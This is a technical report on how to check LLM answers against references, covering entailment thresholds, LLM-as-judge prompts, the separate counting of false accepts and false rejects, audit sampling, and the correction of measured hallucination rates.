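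Regex scoring also changed the ranking of the 36 models. On multiple-choice tasks it underestimated Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 24 points, and the model fell almost 18 places on average. It measured Gemma-3 4B's accuracy almost exactly, and that model rose six places as others fell. In mathematics, Llama-3 70B lost 30 points and 13 places, almost entirely because it didn't put its answers in the requested format.

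On questions about a passage, the larger Gemma models almost always followed the format but still lost about 28 to 31 points, often because their answers were too wordy to match the reference.

This explains why one attempt to save computing time gained little. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried regex first and used the encoder only when regex could not find an answer. On questions about a passage, accuracy rose from 73% to 75%, because regex still rejected wordy answers that it could find but not match. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) combines the two methods better for TriviaQA. String matching accepts the answers that match, and a language model judges the rest. This design can correct the false rejects of string matching, but not its false accepts.

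The encoder takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. It lost little accuracy on answers from models left out of its training data. Removing the question from its input made almost no difference on multiple-choice and mathematics tasks but lowered accuracy by five points on questions about a passage. The tests covered only English tasks with clear answers, and none required free-text factual answers from memory, so an evaluator should audit the encoder on such answers before using it to judge them.

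### Which probability to use

The obvious score to take from a classifier with three labels is the probability of entailment, but Minjae Lee and colleagues use one minus the probability of contradiction. Since the three probabilities add up to one, this equals the probability of entailment plus the probability of neutral, so missing information counts in the answer's favour.

The invented probabilities below show the effect for the reference answer "Barcelona hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics." Each score has a threshold of 0.5.

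| Generated answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Verdict by entailment | One minus contradiction | Verdict by that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1992 Summer Olympics took place in Barcelona. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Accept | 0.99 | Accept |
| Barcelona hosted the Games of the XXV Olympiad. | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Accept | 0.90 | Accept |
| A Spanish city hosted the Games. | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | Reject | 0.96 | Accept |
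| Madrid hosted the Games. | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | Reject | 0.05 | Reject |

The two scores give different results for the vague answer about the Spanish city, which is the neutral case. Raising the threshold for one minus contradiction would not solve this, because the vague answer scores 0.96 and the correct answer about the XXV Olympiad scores only 0.90. Any threshold that rejects the vague answer also rejects the correct one. An evaluator who has chosen the forward rule should therefore use the probability of entailment. One minus contradiction suits the non-contradiction rule.

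A threshold of 0.5 on entailment is slightly stricter than taking the most likely label. If entailment has a probability of 0.45 and the other two labels have 0.35 and 0.20, entailment is the most likely label, but the answer fails the threshold. To require entailment in both directions, the evaluator can run the classifier once in each direction and use the lower score.

If the check already requires an entailment probability above 0.5, also requiring a contradiction probability below 0.5 rejects no additional replies, because the two probabilities cannot both exceed 0.5. The evaluator can instead set a much lower limit for contradiction or test each sentence of the reply separately. Testing sentences separately makes it easier to catch a reply that names Barcelona in one sentence and Madrid in the next.

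### Setting the threshold

For a score *f* and a threshold *τ*, the estimated entailment set of a reference answer *r* is

*Ê*(*r*) = {*g* : *f*(*g*, *r*) ≥ *τ*},

the set of all generated answers *g* that score at least *τ*. Raising *τ* can only remove answers from this set. False accepts therefore fall or stay the same, while false rejects rise or stay the same. The next table uses invented figures for 100 answers, of which 70 are correct.

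| Threshold | False accepts | False rejects | Total errors | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 55% |

The check is almost equally accurate at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but the accuracy it reports for the model under test differs by seven points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that their encoder's accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds, and concluded that the threshold doesn't need tuning for each task. But as the table shows, total accuracy can stay level while one kind of error replaces the other, so an evaluator should count false accepts and false rejects separately.

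The best threshold also depends on what share of the answers are wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 100 answers were correct and the check made each kind of error at the same rate as before. A threshold of 0.5 would then produce about 14 errors and a threshold of 0.9 about 9. The share of wrong answers can differ this much between datasets. In the human-labelled answers that Valjakka and colleagues collected, 72% were hallucinations on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, compared with 30% on TriviaQA.

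A threshold chosen on other data can perform poorly. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) tested this with nine datasets of texts labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source. With a threshold chosen on eight of them, the T5-11B entailment model correctly labelled an average of 74% of the texts in the ninth. With a threshold chosen on only one dataset, its average accuracy on the others was 67%.

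Opitz suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the distribution of T5-11B's scores, most of which are close to 0 or 1. Small changes in the threshold therefore have little effect on the check's results, but a threshold high enough to reject a wrong answer that scores 0.99 would also reject almost every other answer.

The safest approach is to choose the threshold using human-labelled answers from the same dataset and the same kinds of models, then measure the error rates on a separate labelled sample. Using one sample for both makes the check look better than it is. Without labels, 0.5 is a reasonable default, provided the evaluator fixes it before seeing the results and applies it to every model. Evaluators who need a guaranteed limit on errors can use a statistical procedure to choose the threshold.

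### What to record

Another team can repeat the evaluation only if it knows about every choice that could change a verdict. The record should include:

- the converter, with its version and any prompt, and the converted statements themselves
- the exact name and version of the scorer, its prompt and settings, and the maximum length of text it reads
- the direction of the test, the score, the threshold and the data used to choose it
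- the treatment of refusals, numerical differences and replies from which the grader returned no valid verdict
- the score and verdict for every answer

The converted statements are worth keeping because the conversion software may be unavailable later. The team that built *DART* (2020), a dataset for turning tables into text, converted questions into statements with Demszky and colleagues' rule-based converter because the code for the neural version had not been released. The team then removed bad sentences by hand.

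Numerical tolerance is easy to overlook. *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that whether two answers are equivalent can depend on unwritten assumptions. One of the CompassVerifier prompts allows a 1% difference for decimal numbers, so it would accept 3.15 for a reference answer of 3.14, while a check that requires the same number would reject it.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) is a good example of how to document a language-model grader. It names the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gives the temperature as zero, so the grader always chooses its most likely next word. The researchers kept the hardware and software fixed but still describe the grader's output as only "(almost) deterministic". They also had two graders from other model families rejudge some of the answers, to look for errors specific to the first. Saving the individual scores makes such comparisons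 easier and lets other researchers try a different threshold without rerunning the scorer.

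## Sorting answers into four cases and computing the error rates

To find out how far a reported error rate is off, an evaluator needs to know whether each answer is correct and whether the check accepted it. Minjae Lee and colleagues use these two facts to sort answers into four cases. Let *e* be 1 if the answer belongs to the true entailment set and 0 otherwise. Let *ê* be 1 if the answer belongs to the estimated set, meaning the check accepts it, and 0 if the check rejects it.

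| | Check accepts (*ê* = 1) | Check rejects (*ê* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (*e* = 1) | True entailment | False non-entailment (false reject) |
| Wrong answer (*e* = 0) | False entailment (false accept) | True non-entailment |

In these names, "true" and "false" refer to whether the check's verdict is correct, not whether the answer is, so a true non-entailment is a wrong answer that the check correctly rejected.

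One line of the paper's appendix swaps the two values of *e*, giving *e* = 0 for answers inside the true entailment set. This must be a misprint, because the main text defines *e* as 1 for those answers and the formula for the error rate counts wrong answers as *e* = 0.

### From the measured error rate to the true one

The check gives *ê* for every answer, so the evaluator knows P(*ê* = 0), the share of answers it rejected. This is the error rate that usually gets published. The evaluator wants P(*e* = 0), the share that are actually wrong. Lemma 1 in the paper connects the two:

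P(*e* = 0) = P(*e* = 0, *ê* = 1) − P(*e* = 1, *ê* = 0) + P(*ê* = 0)

In words, the true error rate equals the false entailment rate, minus the false non-entailment rate, plus the measured rejection rate.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The check either accepts or rejects each wrong answer, so P(*e* = 0) = P(*e* = 0, *ê* = 1) + P(*e* = 0, *ê* = 0).
2. Each rejected answer is either correct or wrong, so P(*ê* = 0) = P(*e* = 1, *ê* = 0) + P(*e* = 0, *ê* = 0).
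3. Both equations contain the term for true non-entailments. Solving the equation in step 2 for that term and substituting the result into step 1 gives the lemma.

Minjae Lee and colleagues state the lemma for the answers a model returns when it is allowed to say "I don't know", and then bound its terms. But the proof needs no assumptions about the model or the check, so the lemma holds for any set of answers.

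Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly. The check rejects 80 of the correct answers and accepts 30 of the 200 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

By the lemma, the true error rate is the measured 25% plus the false accepts (3%) minus the false rejects (8%), which gives 20%. The signs reverse for accuracy, so the true accuracy is the measured 75% minus the false accepts plus the false rejects, which gives 80%. An evaluator can correct a published error rate or accuracy this way by estimating the false accepts and false rejects from a labelled sample.

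### Rates over all answers and rates within a class

The 3% and 8% in the lemma are shares of all 1,000 answers. Within each class, the check accepted 30 of the 200 wrong answers, or 15%, and rejected 80 of the 800 correct ones, or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Chungpa Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a check by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Here, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 85%.

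Putting the within-class rates into the lemma gives a "corrected" error rate of 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.30. This is further from the true rate of 0.20 than the uncorrected rate was.

Reusing the 3% and 8% for another model is the opposite mistake, because these rates depend on how often the model is right as well as on the check. Suppose a weaker model gets only 400 of the 1,000 questions right, and the check has the same sensitivity and specificity on its answers. The check rejects 40 correct answers and accepts 90 wrong ones, so it rejects 550 in all. The measured error rate is 55%, and the true one is 60%. Reusing the old rates gives 0.03 − 0.08 + 0.55 = 0.50, which is ten points too low. The correct rates for this model are 9% and 4%, which give 0.09 − 0.04 + 0.55 = 0.60.

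The check therefore made the better model look five points worse than it was and the weaker model five points better. Sensitivity and specificity are the figures to reuse when evaluating another model, but only if the check treats both models' answers alike, which the evaluator has to test.

Someone reading a list of rejected answers also needs to know what share of them are correct. Of the 250 rejected answers, 80 are correct, so 32% of the supposed hallucinations are not errors. Of the 750 accepted answers, only 4% are wrong.

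A check can agree with people on most answers and still be useless. The check in the example labels 89% of the answers correctly. One that accepted everything would label 80% correctly, because 80% of the answers are correct, and the error rate computed from its labels would be zero. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, make the same point about language-model judges that accept most answers. Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0.75 for the check in the example but 0 for the one that accepts everything.

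### Errors that cancel

When false accepts and false rejects are equal in number, the first two terms of the lemma cancel. Suppose the check rejects 80 of the 800 correct answers, as before, but also accepts 80 of the 200 wrong ones. It then rejects 80 + 120 = 200 answers, so the measured error rate equals the true rate of 20%. Yet 160 of its labels are wrong, and 80 of the 200 answers it rejects are correct.

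Valjakka and colleagues used BERTScore to label 300 answers from Llama-3-8B. The resulting hallucination rate was within a third of a percentage point of the human figure of 44.7%, but 101 of the labels were wrong, with 50 false rejects and 51 false accepts. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, matched the human rate exactly under one prompt, with 24 errors of each kind. The two methods estimated the hallucination rate almost equally well, even though BERTScore mislabelled more than twice as many answers.

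A check with fewer errors can give a less accurate overall rate. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue, using a language model to judge whether each title was listed. On Amazon toys the judge mislabelled 22% of the titles, but errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled, so its estimate of the rate was off by only 1.3 percentage points. On Yelp businesses it mislabelled 7.5%, but every error went in the same direction, so its estimate was off by 7.5 points.

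Ravikumar chose this judge because its net error was small across all three catalogues. That criterion suits a study that publishes rates, but not one that relies on the individual labels.

Whether the errors cancel also depends on the accuracy of the model under test. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, they cancel only when 60% of the answers are correct, because the check then makes 60 errors of each kind per 1,000 answers. The check overcounts wrong answers for a more accurate model and undercounts them for a less accurate one. The same check can therefore give the right total for last year's model and the wrong total for this year's.

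### Which class a paper calls positive

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" often cause confusion because papers differ on which class is positive. Chungpa Lee and colleagues and Choi and colleagues treat "correct" as positive, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the check accepted. Valjakka and colleagues treat "hallucinated" as positive, so their false positive is a correct answer that the check labelled a hallucination, which this report calls a false reject.

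In the 1,000-answer example, one convention gives 30 false positives and a false positive rate of 15%, while the other gives 80 false positives and a rate of 10%. Switching conventions also swaps the values of sensitivity and specificity, but overall agreement and Youden's *J* stay the same.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses both conventions. The positive class is "hallucinated" for one of its judges and a self-report that matches the model's true behaviour for another.

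If it is unclear whether "false positive" means a false accept or a false reject, readers can work it out from the published numbers. For BERTScore on answers from Gemma-2-9B, Valjakka and colleagues list 56 false positives and 21 false negatives, and the measured hallucination rate was 11.7 points above the human one. The measured rate can be higher only if false rejects outnumber false accepts, so the 56 must be false rejects.

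### Drawing the audit sample

An evaluator who has run only the check knows that it accepted 750 answers and rejected 250, but not how many in each group are correct. To find out, people have to label some of these answers themselves, and those form the audit sample.

The simplest design is to pick answers at random from the evaluation. A random sample of 200 from the running example would contain, on average, 144 true entailments, 16 false rejects, 6 false accepts and 34 true non-entailments. With exactly those counts, a standard 95% interval for sensitivity would run from 84% to 94%. The interval for specificity would be about twice as wide, from 71% to 93%, because it is based on only 40 wrong answers.

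It is harder to find enough wrong answers when the model is more accurate. Choi and colleagues note that nobody knows which answers are wrong until people label them, so finding enough wrong ones can mean screening many others. Collecting 100 wrong answers takes about 500 labels if the error rate is 20%, and about 2,000 if it is 5%. Ravikumar's labelled sample contained only three titles that were missing from the film catalogue. When he used these to correct the film results, three of the four models had hallucination rates below zero.

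One remedy is to oversample the answers that the check rejected, since most wrong answers are among them. The evaluator must then weight the results, or the error rates will be badly distorted. Suppose people label 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from the running example, and each sample has the same proportion of correct answers as the group it came from.

| | Labelled | Weight | Estimated total |
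|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct | 96 | 7.5 | 720 |
| Accepted and wrong | 4 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Rejected and correct | 32 | 2.5 | 80 |
| Rejected and wrong | 68 | 2.5 | 170 |

The unweighted counts give a sensitivity of 96/128, or 75%, and a specificity of 68/72, or 94%, while the true values are 90% and 85%. Each accepted answer in the sample represents 7.5 answers in the full set, and each rejected one represents 2.5. Multiplying the counts by these weights recovers the original table.

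*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* applies weights of this kind. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) instead samples evenly across the judge's scores and reports unweighted agreement figures, warning that they describe the sample and not the whole benchmark.

Oversampling rejected answers produces more wrong answers (72 instead of 40) but fewer false accepts (4 instead of 6), because false accepts occur only among accepted answers. An evaluator who worries that the check is too lenient should therefore label more accepted answers, even though most of them will be correct.

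Evaluators can also group answers by the confidence that the model under test reports. Choi and colleagues show that this works even if the model is badly overconfident, provided that people label a random sample within each group and the evaluator weights the groups by size. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, where its true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels divided in proportion to group size, the estimated accuracy had a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, slightly better than the roughly 2.8 points that the usual formula gives for plain random sampling. Dividing the labels equally among the groups raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into one or two groups.

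If several models answer the same questions, the evaluator should sample questions and keep every model's answer to each. Valjakka and colleagues chose 300 questions and labelled three answers to each, so they could compare the models on the same questions. Answers to one question tend to share its difficulties, such as an incomplete reference answer, so 900 answers to 300 questions provide less information than answers to 900 different questions. They therefore calculated the uncertainty in their agreement figure by resampling whole questions.

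### Labelling the sample

Raters need to apply the rule that the evaluation is meant to measure. Minjae Lee and colleagues labelled 7,374 answers from Alpaca-7B and 4,595 from GPT-3.5-Turbo by asking whether each one entailed the reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues asked whether each answer was factually correct. A check can look poor against one set of labels and good against the other, so error rates measured under different rules are not comparable.

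Raters should not see the check's verdict or the name of the model, since either could influence them. Ravikumar's labelling form showed the judge's verdict. He later relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden and got the same result for 95% of them, but the second form also had some different catalogue entries, so the comparison does not show whether the verdict had influenced him.

He discarded an earlier round of his labels, which had a worse flaw. The form showed only the catalogue entries that the program under test had found, so the rater could not see the entries it missed, and the program appeared never to miss anything. The equivalent mistake with an entailment check would be to show raters only the converted statements. If the converter dropped or changed part of an answer, the raters would judge the altered text and the error would not appear in the audit. Raters should see the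 original question, the reference answer and the model's full reply.

In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two raters labelled 60 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the researchers settled the eight disagreements before comparing the labels with the verdicts. The judge had accepted none of the 34 wrong answers but had rejected 10 of the 26 correct ones. All ten were paraphrases, alternative names or equivalent units, which suggests the grading prompt needs to cover these cases. The absence of false accepts does not rule out a false-accept rate of 8%, because a judge with that rate would accept none of 34 wrong answers about one time in seventeen.

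Disagreement among raters limits how precisely an audit can measure the check. Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label 300 of their 900 answers, and the two raters disagreed on 29, or 9.7%. The disagreement rate ranged from 6% on HotpotQA to 14% on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

Two people who each mislabel 5% of answers at random would disagree about this often. Suppose one of them audits a perfect check in the running example. The rater mislabels 40 of the 800 correct answers as wrong and 10 of the 200 wrong answers as correct. The rater has then labeled 230 answers as wrong, 40 of which are actually correct. The perfect check accepts those 40, so it appears to accept 17% of wrong answers. Its apparent sensitivity is still nearly 99%, because only 10 of the 770 answers the rater labeled as correct are actually wrong.

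Human mistakes therefore most distort the estimate for the smaller class, which is usually the wrong answers. The formulas of Chungpa Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that a fixed procedure resolves their disagreements. To come closer to this in practice, two people can label every audited answer and a third can decide the disputed ones. If the budget does not allow this, the second rater can concentrate on answers where the first rater and the check disagree, but that will bias the results in the check's favour, because nobody re-examines answers where both made the same mistake.

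Some answers will remain undecided, and dropping even a few can matter. Ravikumar dropped four undecided items out of 205, and two of them came from a group that was left with only three labels. Computing the error rates twice, counting the undecided answers first as correct and then as wrong, shows whether they affect the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing the sample's design and size along with the sensitivity, specificity and their confidence intervals.

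## How often the checks disagree with people, and in which direction

Valjakka and colleagues ran one of the most detailed audits of checks on short factual questions. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA, 101 from HotpotQA and 99 from TruthfulQA, and collected answers to each from three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One annotator labelled 499 of the 900 answers correct and 401 wrong. The labels were for factual correctness, so true details missing from the reference did not count against an answer. The researchers then ran word-overlap measures, an entailment classifier and seven language-model graders on the same answers.

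On the 300 answers that a second person also labelled, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.88. Kappa corrects agreement for chance and equals (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement, here 0.903, and *c* is the agreement two people would reach by labelling at random in the same proportions, here about 0.50. No check agreed as closely with the first annotator over all 900 answers as the second annotator did on those 300.

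### Entailment and word overlap

The entailment classifier was a version of T5-11B trained on six collections of sentence pairs. The researchers used it for the reverse test, which checks whether the reference answer entails the generated one. Each cell in the table gives the number of false rejects, then the number of false accepts.

| Check | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | All 900 answers |
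|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, threshold 0.5 | 155 / 1 | 175 / 3 | 138 / 2 | 468 / 6 |
| Entailment, threshold 0.01 | 62 / 32 | 91 / 31 | 34 / 57 | 187 / 120 |
| ROUGE-L | 25 / 68 | 26 / 46 | 12 / 81 | 63 / 195 |
| BERTScore | 50 / 51 | 56 / 21 | 40 / 51 | 146 / 123 |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier rejected 155 of Llama-3-8B's 166 correct answers and accepted one of its 134 wrong ones. The classifier's kappa was 0.053, which means agreement was barely better than chance. Across all three models, it accepted only 37 answers.

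A lower threshold helped, but the classifier still mislabelled a third of the answers at 0.01, the threshold that agreed best with the human labels for every model. An evaluator without such labels could not tune the threshold this way.

ROUGE-L made about three false accepts for every false reject, but this result depends on its low thresholds. For each model, the researchers chose a threshold on two thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third, rotating the thirds. The chosen thresholds averaged 0.07 for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.03 for Mistral-7B, far below the 0.3 to 0.5 used in published papers. The thresholds are low because the answers are long. If a 50-word answer contains a two-word reference, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.04, so it scores 0.08. A threshold of 0.3 would reject that answer, and most of ROUGE-L's errors would then be false rejects.

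*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), an earlier paper on estimating how unsure a model is, compared the 0.3 rule with hand judgments of 200 answers and found that they agreed well on both TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions. The answers in the two studies probably differed in length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) had four people label each of 450 answers and found that the best ROUGE-L threshold varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were.

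The recall version of ROUGE-L counts only the share of the reference that appears in the answer, so it does not penalize long answers. In the same study, this version with a threshold of 1 agreed with people more than the usual version did. However, a model can score well on it by listing several wrong answers beside the right one. Language-model graders and AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts, agreed with people most.

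### The effect of the grader's prompt

Valjakka and colleagues gave each of the seven graders two main prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and forbids outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt explains that a detail can be missing from the reference without contradicting it, and gives a series of yes-or-no questions for reaching a verdict. The table totals the errors over all 900 answers.

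| Grader | False rejects, faithfulness | False accepts, faithfulness | False rejects, factual | False accepts, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

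All seven graders rejected fewer correct answers and accepted more wrong ones under the factual-correctness prompt than under the faithfulness prompt, and each made fewer errors in total. GPT-5.4 changed most. On Mistral-7B's answers, it rejected 144 of the 147 correct ones and accepted none of the 153 wrong ones under the faithfulness prompt. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it rejected 40 correct answers and accepted 17 wrong ones.

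Many of GPT-5.4's false rejects were probably correct by the faithfulness prompt's definition and counted as mistakes only by the annotator's standard. With the same instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 made far fewer false rejects, and its results changed little when the prompt changed. Switching graders can therefore change the standard applied even when the prompt stays the same. The experiments do not explain why the two graders behaved so differently.

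Llama-3-8B erred in the opposite direction, accepting 260 of the 401 wrong answers (65%) under the factual-correctness prompt. Yet it and the other six graders had all passed a preliminary test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true extra detail and a correct answer with a false one. A few clear-cut examples can confirm that a grader is able to follow the rule, but it still needs to be audited on real answers.

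The two prompts also differ in length and layout, so the researchers wrote two more to separate the effect of the rule from that of the format. One states the faithfulness rule in the longer format with the yes-or-no questions. The other states the factual-correctness rule in a few lines, including the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." GPT-5-mini graded all 900 answers again under each of the four prompts.

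| Rule | Format | False rejects | False accepts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Short | 266 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Faithfulness | Long | 317 | 15 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | Short | 60 | 67 | 0.71 |
| Factual correctness | Long | 56 | 60 | 0.74 |

Most of the gain in agreement came from the rule. Under the factual-correctness rule, the long format raised kappa by only 0.025, and under the faithfulness rule it lowered agreement. An even longer factual-correctness prompt, with extra instructions for unusual cases, did not consistently improve agreement. An evaluator who wants labels for factual correctness can therefore get most of the benefit by stating the rule in a sentence or two.

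### From error counts to hallucination rates

These errors can make a model look almost completely unreliable. The annotator found hallucinations in 153 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, a true rate of 51.0%. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected all 153 of those answers and 144 correct ones, for a measured rate of 297/300, or 99.0%. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it rejected 136 wrong answers and 40 correct ones, for a measured rate of 176/300, or 58.7%. The same calculation gives the other rates in this table.

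| Source of the labels | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Entailment, threshold 0.5 | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 30.3% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 48.3% | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |

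On the same 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, the entailment classifier counted more than three times as many hallucinations as ROUGE-L. The classifier rejected nearly every answer, which hid most of the difference between the models. Gemma-2-9B's true hallucination rate is 13 points lower than Mistral-7B's, but the classifier's measured rates for them are one point apart.

ROUGE-L reversed the human ranking of the models. Mistral-7B hallucinated most according to the human labels and least according to ROUGE-L, which accepted 81 of Mistral-7B's 153 wrong answers. This was partly because Mistral-7B had its own, lower threshold for acceptance, which suited its longer answers. A common threshold would have changed the rates but penalised the longest answers most.

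### Removing the added detail

The researchers suspected that the faithfulness prompt produced so many false rejects because the answers contained more than the reference did. To test this, they took the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled free of hallucinations and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, remove the extra material. It could delete words but not add, change or reorder them. People then compared each shortened answer with the original, without seeing the reference or any grader's label, and excluded two in which the editing had failed.

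The remaining 138 answers shrank from an average of 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini graded both versions under the faithfulness prompt. It rejected 73 of the originals (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened answers (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from rejected to accepted, and four went the other way.

In one of the 45 cases, the question was which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference was "Melbourne". The full answer added that Melbourne is the capital of the state of Victoria. GPT-5-mini rejected this answer and accepted the shortened one.

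Because the test compared two versions of each answer, this is good evidence that added detail caused many of the false rejects. It was not the only cause, since 28 answers failed in both versions. The result also does not show that evaluators should shorten answers before grading them. The test included only correct answers, and cutting an answer to its core would also delete false details, which the factual-correctness standard is meant to catch.

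Even under the better prompt, the three best graders disagreed with the annotator on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, compared with 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens. The researchers had also capped the length of the replies, which cut off 258 of the 900, most of them answers to TruthfulQA questions. On these truncated answers, GPT-5-mini's kappa under the factual-correctness prompt was 0.53, compared with 0.80 on complete answers. The second annotator's agreement with the first also fell, but only from 0.83 to 0.75, so the truncated answers were harder for people too.

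### What is known about the forward test

The classifier's poor results come only from the reverse test, which fails an answer for a true addition like the one about Melbourne. Valjakka and colleagues did not run the forward test, which ignores additions. On the same 900 answers, it should make far fewer false rejects. It should also make more false accepts, because the annotator counted a right answer with a false detail as wrong.

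They did run another measure, BARTScore, in both directions. BARTScore uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given another. With thresholds chosen as for ROUGE-L, the probability of the answer given the reference gave 156 false rejects and 162 false accepts. The probability of the reference given the answer, which corresponds to the forward direction, gave 88 false rejects and 180 false accepts. This fits the expected pattern, but a probable text is not necessarily an entailed one, so the comparison is only suggestive.

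Yao and Barbosa come closest to a direct comparison, having published how often two of their rules agreed with human labels. Averaged over the five systems, the forward test alone agreed with people on 89.9% of answers to Natural Questions and 93.1% of answers to TriviaQA. When a pass in either direction was enough, agreement was 90.0% and 94.3%.

The human labellers in that study accepted more vague answers than the forward test does. The two rules differ only on answers that the reference entails but that do not entail the reference. The published figures imply that people accepted about half of these answers on Natural Questions and about six in ten on TriviaQA. The forward test rejects all of them, which is an error only if the evaluator wants to accept vaguer answers.

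Results for answers with extra content, which pass only the forward test, differed between the two datasets. On Natural Questions, the odds that people accepted such an answer were 1.35 times the odds for an answer that passed both tests. On TriviaQA they were 0.17 times as high, though only 168 of the 9,690 answers were of this type. These comparisons exclude the system that copies its answers from passages.

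These results suggest that a forward test can work much better than the reverse test did on the 900 answers, but the two studies used different answers, labels and entailment models. Even within the study by Yao and Barbosa, replacing GPT-3.5 with a small converter and a DeBERTa classifier lowered agreement on Natural Questions by 4 to 6 points for each system. No published study appears to give separate counts of false accepts and false rejects for both directions on the same human labels, so an evaluator who needs these figures will have to collect them in an audit.

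### Audits of other answers and newer graders

Feng and colleagues used their fact-based labels to compare several types of check on fresh answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table gives the average credit each check withheld from correct answers and gave to wrong ones. For a yes-or-no check, these are the false-reject and false-accept rates.

| Check | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
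|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Token F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Answer contains the reference string | 28% | 6% |
| BEM, the trained matcher of Bulian and colleagues | 15% | 40% |
| PEDANTS, another trained matcher | 16% | 32% |
| Language model, yes or no | 20% | 3% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 8% | 7% |

The string rules and the yes-or-no grader were too strict, while the trained matchers were too lenient. Incomplete reference lists explain much of the grader's strictness. During development, a similar grader made 66 false rejects and 5 false accepts on 624 answers, mostly where the list was incomplete. Rewording the prompt would not fix these errors. The grader in the last row, which searches Wikipedia for the missing evidence, made far fewer false rejects than the yes-or-no grader but accepted more wrong answers.

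False rejects also outnumber false accepts in other recent audits. *LazyMem* (2026) examined answers to questions about long conversation histories. On the LoCoMo dataset, people overturned 294 of the grader's 3,768 labels, and 293 of these were false rejects. On a second dataset, LongMemEval, the grader agreed with people on 97.4% of 1,300 labels. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) audited a grader on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and found false rejects in 10.8% of cases and false accepts in 0.9%. As a result, GPT-4o's measured error rate was 37.9%, while its true rate was 28.0%. One cause was that the grader could reject an answer for lacking detail, even though it was consistent with the facts and a person would have accepted it.

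The form of the reply can matter more than the grader. *Grading the Grader* (2026) tested a data-analysis system on 153 tasks, most of which called for a single number. When the researchers prompted the system for a final answer, the grader accepted 70 of the 72 correct results. Without that prompt, it accepted only 25. It accepted no wrong results either way. A better grader would have recovered few of the rejected correct results, because most of the long first replies contained no identifiable number. Asking the model under test to end with a short answer is an easy way to avoid this problem.

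Longer answers with no single short conclusion are still difficult to judge. For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), one of the researchers compared pairs of answers and recorded which was better. ROUGE-L, AlignScore and a language-model grader all matched these preferences acceptably on short answers, but judging long ones was much harder. The check used only 50 pairs from each dataset, too few to give precise error rates.

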